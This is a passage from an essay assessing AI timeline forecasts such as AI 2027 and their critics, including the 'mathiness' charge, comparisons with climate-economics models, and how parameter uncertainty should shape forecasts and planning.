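The first step holds for d in the AI Futures Model, where Kwa shifted the forecast date of the automated coder by about two decades by changing d alone. But the effect depends on how far a forecast extrapolates. AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps method extended the horizon only from about 2.5 hours to about 100, or 5.3 doublings. With that method's three-month doubling time, these doublings take 16 months under exponential growth and 13 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. The forecasters then added about two years for further gaps, which they estimated directly, making the forecast less sensitive to the shape of the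 curve but more dependent on other guesses.

"No data" is slightly too strong for d, because the horizons measured in 2026 are evidence against the fastest of titotal's six curves, although they cannot distinguish a d of 0.9 from a d of 1. The second step is weaker still for other influential parameters, such as the growth of software efficiency, which researchers have estimated from data several times, with widely differing results.

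The third step is partly right. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and evidence but still disagreed by about four years, so the difference came from judgement. Raising d from 0.92 to 1.1 can delay the forecast date by more than a decade, so a forecaster could also choose d to get a preferred date.

However, the date can differ from what the modeller already believed, because a model can correct mistakes about what their opinions imply. When the AI Futures Project fixed a bug in AI 2027's timelines model, Lifland's median moved by nine months, although none of his inputs had changed. Such corrections don't make the opinions themselves any better supported.

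### The charge of mathiness

The fourth step concerns how forecasters present their results. Massimo Canducci (2025), in *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, accuses AI 2027 of "mathiness", meaning that its graphs and equations make speculation look like science. He grants that the scenario usefully widened the range of futures people consider, but thinks policy should not be based on it.

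The term "mathiness" comes from the economist Paul Romer, although Canducci credits it to cognitive scientists. Romer used it to criticize growth theory, the field from which takeoff models borrow their equations. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer 2015) defines the term more narrowly than Canducci does. In Romer's account, good mathematical theory ties its words tightly to its symbols and its theoretical claims to evidence, while mathiness also mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between them. His example is a paper that added an input called "location" to the production of goods, though the input had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing observable.

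By this definition, a guessed parameter is not mathiness if the modeller says what it means and that it is a guess. The parameter d meets the first condition because it describes how much extra effective compute each doubling of a measurable horizon requires. Research taste is closer to what Romer criticized, because researchers have only begun to measure it.

The charge applies more to parts of AI 2027's presentation than to its equations. The published text described a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation never used that curve, and the website showed a graph that did not come from the model. Readers could easily have thought the forecast had more evidence behind it than it did. Neither titotal nor Canducci tested how many readers thought so.

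Romer does not count honest errors as mathiness. He found a mistake in a proof by Robert Lucas and called such oversights "distressingly easy" to make. He was much more critical of another paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll because they kept a misleading claim after he and others had pointed out the problem. The AI Futures Project paid its critics and corrected most of what they found, so its bugs look more like honest errors.

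Romer also worried that if readers cannot tell mathiness from real theory, they will stop taking any equations seriously, and authors will then have little reason to do careful work. titotal, for example, writes that if AI 2027 is forecasting at its best, then perhaps people should not take forecasting very seriously.

### The same dispute in climate economics

Economists have had a similar argument about integrated assessment models, which combine models of the climate and the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of CO2. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy.

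His main example is the discount rate, which determines how much future damage counts today. In the simplest version it is

R = δ + η · g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, δ is how much less we value a later generation's welfare, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern set δ at about 0 and η at 1, while William Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2. If consumption grows 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is then worth about $14 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's. Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton and Nordhaus's implied $20 or less, and the difference came mostly from such inputs.

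Modellers often respond to doubts about their inputs by drawing those inputs from probability distributions. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that we can learn "nothing" from applying arbitrary distributions to arbitrary equations. He had earlier tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and they led to very different estimates of the value of avoiding that warming.

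The choice of equation has the same problem. Nordhaus's model makes economic damage depend on the square of the temperature increase, but Pindyck sees no theory or data that favour the square over the cube. If simplified versions of both equations are set to give a 2% loss of output at 3°C, the squared version gives a 7.5% loss at 6°C and the cubed version gives a 14% loss.

#### How far the comparison holds

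The discount rate is only partly comparable to d. Experiments could measure d, but no measurement could settle the discount rate, because it depends on ethics as well as data. The damage from extreme warming is a closer parallel to the least supported numbers in takeoff models. We have no data on how a modern economy copes with decades of 5°C warming, or on how much a superintelligent researcher would speed up AI progress. Pindyck's objection therefore applies most strongly to AI 2027's multipliers of 250 and 2,000, and much less to the horizon's doubling time, which METR can re-estimate whenever companies release new models.

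Pindyck also seems too harsh on Monte Carlo simulation. Arbitrary distributions can't produce a trustworthy probability, but a modeller can try many of them to see which results depend on the choice. His own test with three distributions was informative for this reason.

#### Replies from climate economists

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, start from what governments need. In 2006 a US agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks and assigned no value to reducing carbon emissions, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. An appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a $14 estimate for global damage and zero for damage to the US alone.

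The $7 figure was hardly rigorous, but the case shows that leaving out an uncertain quantity is not neutral. By omitting it as too uncertain to value, the agency in effect valued it at zero. Metcalf and Stock expect the uncertainty to last longer than policymakers can wait, so they would treat estimating the social cost of carbon as an ongoing process that produces updated estimates.

They also summarise a defence by John Weyant, who thinks the uncertainty comes more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models. If so, abandoning the models would not remove the uncertainty. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) adds that emissions, temperatures and economic effects influence each other, so researchers need models that link them.

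Pindyck instead proposes asking experts for the inputs to a very simple calculation. In his illustration, output 50 years from now might fall by 10%, 30% or 50%, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, which gives an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them gives a rough cost per ton. He later surveyed experts for a version of this method, according to the abstract quoted in himaginary's blog post *炭素の社会的コスト再訪* (2016).

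This is still a model with uncertain inputs, as Pindyck acknowledges, but anyone can follow it. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, compared five alternatives, including expert judgement, and still preferred the integrated models. One of their criteria was that courts should not see the estimate as arbitrary or politically motivated, which matters to a regulator but is not evidence that the models are more accurate.

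Pindyck thinks the possibility of catastrophe should drive climate policy, and that the models are of no use in assessing it. He never argued that climate damage is small, and Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* criticizes opponents of climate policy for misreading his criticism of the models as support for their position. Readers can make the same mistake with criticism of AI timelines if they treat flaws in an argument for 2027 as evidence for 2060.

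### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The AI Futures Project answers titotal much as Metcalf and Stock answer Pindyck. It argues that people already make choices that depend on when AGI arrives, so refusing to forecast leaves their assumption about its timing unstated. Lifland's example is law school, which has a high initial cost and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all such commitments because the future is uncertain is in effect assuming that it may be near.

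The group concedes that AI forecasts cannot meet the standards of physics, but argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares AI 2027 to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare officers for a war without predicting its course. Lifland also considers his newer explicit models far better than his earlier, mostly intuitive estimates.

His own impression is weak evidence for that claim, and the record so far is inconclusive, since forecasters with and without takeoff models made similar errors about 2025 and 2026. titotal's concern also remains, because a model can make people more confident without making them more accurate. On this evidence, the best argument for explicit models is that other people can find and correct mistakes in them.

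Kokotajlo gives the example of a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, with which he disagreed. He found that Sanders's median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above the compute needed to run GPT-4. The two could then discuss that number instead of arguing about whether AGI is near. Specific numbers also helped titotal, who could calculate the consequences of "each doubling takes 10% less time" and compare them with past data. A vaguer claim, such as "AI progress will speed up", would have given a critic little to test.

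Explicit assumptions don't require a complicated model, though. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, dynomight argues that simulations are most useful when a system follows well-understood rules that interact in complex ways, as in climate physics. To forecast the number of countries with nuclear weapons, dynomight would trust a good forecaster's intuition more than a simulation, because nobody knows the rules well enough. In dynomight's view, AI 2027's horizon method gains little from its mathematics because it mostly extends a single line on a graph.

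Takeoff after automation is a harder case. Compute, labour and software affect each other, and a simulation should help because feedback loops are hard to reason about intuitively. But modellers don't know well how these factors interact, so a takeoff model is more useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies than for predicting a date.

dynomight's own method was to draw 50 plausible curves by hand through the 80% horizons and count how many reached each threshold:

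| | 1-month horizon | 1-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of curves that get there before 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| Early date (10th percentile) | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| Late date (90th percentile) | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

Even this simple table is easy to misread. The 10th percentile for a 10-year horizon is earlier than the 10th percentile for a 1-year horizon, although every rising curve must reach 1 year first, so the percentiles apparently cover only the curves that reach each threshold. If so, only about 49% of all the curves reach a 10-year horizon by 2045, and the overall median is after 2045 instead of in 2037. Readers can find this problem because dynomight published the assumptions and results in full.

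### Which claims survive wide parameter ranges

The claims in a forecast can need different amounts of support. The next table starts from the 80% horizon of about one hour that METR measured in February 2026. It combines the three doubling times from METR's January estimates with three values of d, and assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

| Doubling time at the start | d | One work-month | Ten work-years |
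|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 131 days | 1 | late 2028 | early 2031 |
| 196 days | 1.1 | mid-2031 | late 2041 |

Weakly supported parameters do discredit forecasts of a specific year. The dates in the table differ by 14 years, and each combination of inputs has some support. Corrections to a model can also overturn a precise date, as when they moved AI 2027's median by more than two years.

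Weakly supported parameters don't discredit a range that covers the plausible parameter values and equations. "Between 2027 and 2041" covers the parameter values in the table, but every row depends on growth continuing. If horizons level off, as they do on one of titotal's six curves, AI may never reach either threshold. A range therefore needs to include an explicit chance of "much later or never", which the top row of dynomight's table provides.

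Rankings of bottlenecks can be more reliable than predicted dates because some errors affect both sides of a comparison equally. For example, Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is usually a tighter limit than capability holds however fast research labour grows. But the ranking covers only the limits in his model, which leaves out compute for experiments, and that might be the tightest limit.

The claim that early automation cannot be ruled out needs the least support, since one plausible combination of inputs is enough. It still held after the corrections to AI 2027's model, which left about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on this kind of claim to defend AI 2027, which it thinks should move readers towards "maybe it could happen soon".

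However, we can say the same about almost any date. We cannot rule out the last row of the table either. To be useful, the claim needs at least a rough probability, and estimating one again requires judgement about the inputs.

### Why uncertainty favours neither early nor late dates

When forecasters learn that a parameter is less certain than they thought, they should usually make both early and late dates more likely. Suppose a forecaster expects automation in 6 years and gives an 80% chance that this is right to within a factor of two, so that it takes between 3 and 12 years. A critic persuades the forecaster to allow for a factor of four, or 1.5 to 24 years. If both distributions are log-normal, the probabilities change as follows:

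| | Factor of two | Factor of four |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 2% | 15% |
| Median | 6 years | 6 years |
| After more than 20 years | 1% | 13% |

The average waiting time also rises, from about 7 years to about 11, because dates can move much further into the future than towards the present. A reader could conclude that uncertainty favours late dates from the average alone, or early dates from the first row alone.

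A critic has to show that the forecaster's errors lean in one direction to move the median. Some of the criticism of AI 2027 did this by pointing out the interpolation bug and the missing diminishing returns, which both made the original forecast too early. By contrast, the lack of data on d is a reason to widen the forecast in both directions.

"Extreme uncertainty" doesn't imply any particular distribution. AI Futures Project points out that it could mean giving AGI the same chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 1% chance of AGI in the next decade. Spreading the chance evenly over the next 20 years would make that 50%. The answer depends on the period chosen, even though both distributions look impartial.

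Sceptics can also produce false precision. Canducci repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave each of eight conditions for AI 2027's scenario a 5% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.0000000039%, which Marcus calls "indistinguishable from zero". The 5% is as much a guess as AI 2027's 10%. With 50% for each condition the product is 0.4%, and with 80% it is 17%. The calculation also assumes the conditions are independent, although rapid progress in AI would make several of them more likely at once. And a detailed scenario is less likely than its central event, so a tiny probability for the whole scenario would be weak evidence of when AI will automate research.

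### Planning without a reliable date

titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and advises against actions that could go badly wrong if a forecast fails. The AI Futures Project agrees, but adds that a robust plan has to work if AGI comes soon. Their practical disagreement is therefore about how much to give up now in case it does.

A planner often needs to know only whether the probability of early automation is above or below some threshold. Suppose the gain from a law degree would be twice the loss the student would take if AI made the degree worthless. Going is then the better choice as long as the chance of that loss is below two-thirds, so a student who thinks the chance is between 10% and 40% can ignore the dispute over d. If the gain were only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be 20%, which falls within that range, and the student would have good reason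 to study the forecasts closely.

A precaution that prevents a loss 50 times its cost is worth taking if the chance of needing it is above 2%. Weakly supported models can justify such a precaution, because many different assumptions put the chance above 2%. They are not enough to justify a plan that works only if automation arrives in one particular year, such as spending all one's savings by 2028.

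Some choices are hard to hedge. A person who wants to work on AI policy may have to choose between starting now with little expertise and spending five years acquiring it. Starting now is better if automation is near, training first is better if it is far off, and a compromise may do badly in both cases. Waiting for better evidence also loses valuable time if automation is near. Even a rough probability that automation is near is useful for this decision, along with an estimate of how much the person could achieve in each case.

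Governments and companies can sometimes tie a decision to a measurement instead of a date. For example, they might require stronger security once AI has doubled the pace of research. Such a plan depends less on timelines but still depends on takeoff speed. If a safeguard takes a year to build and progress continues at twice its old pace, AI will advance as much during that year as it used to in two years. At ten times the old pace, it will advance as much as it used to in a decade, so the trigger has to come much earlier.
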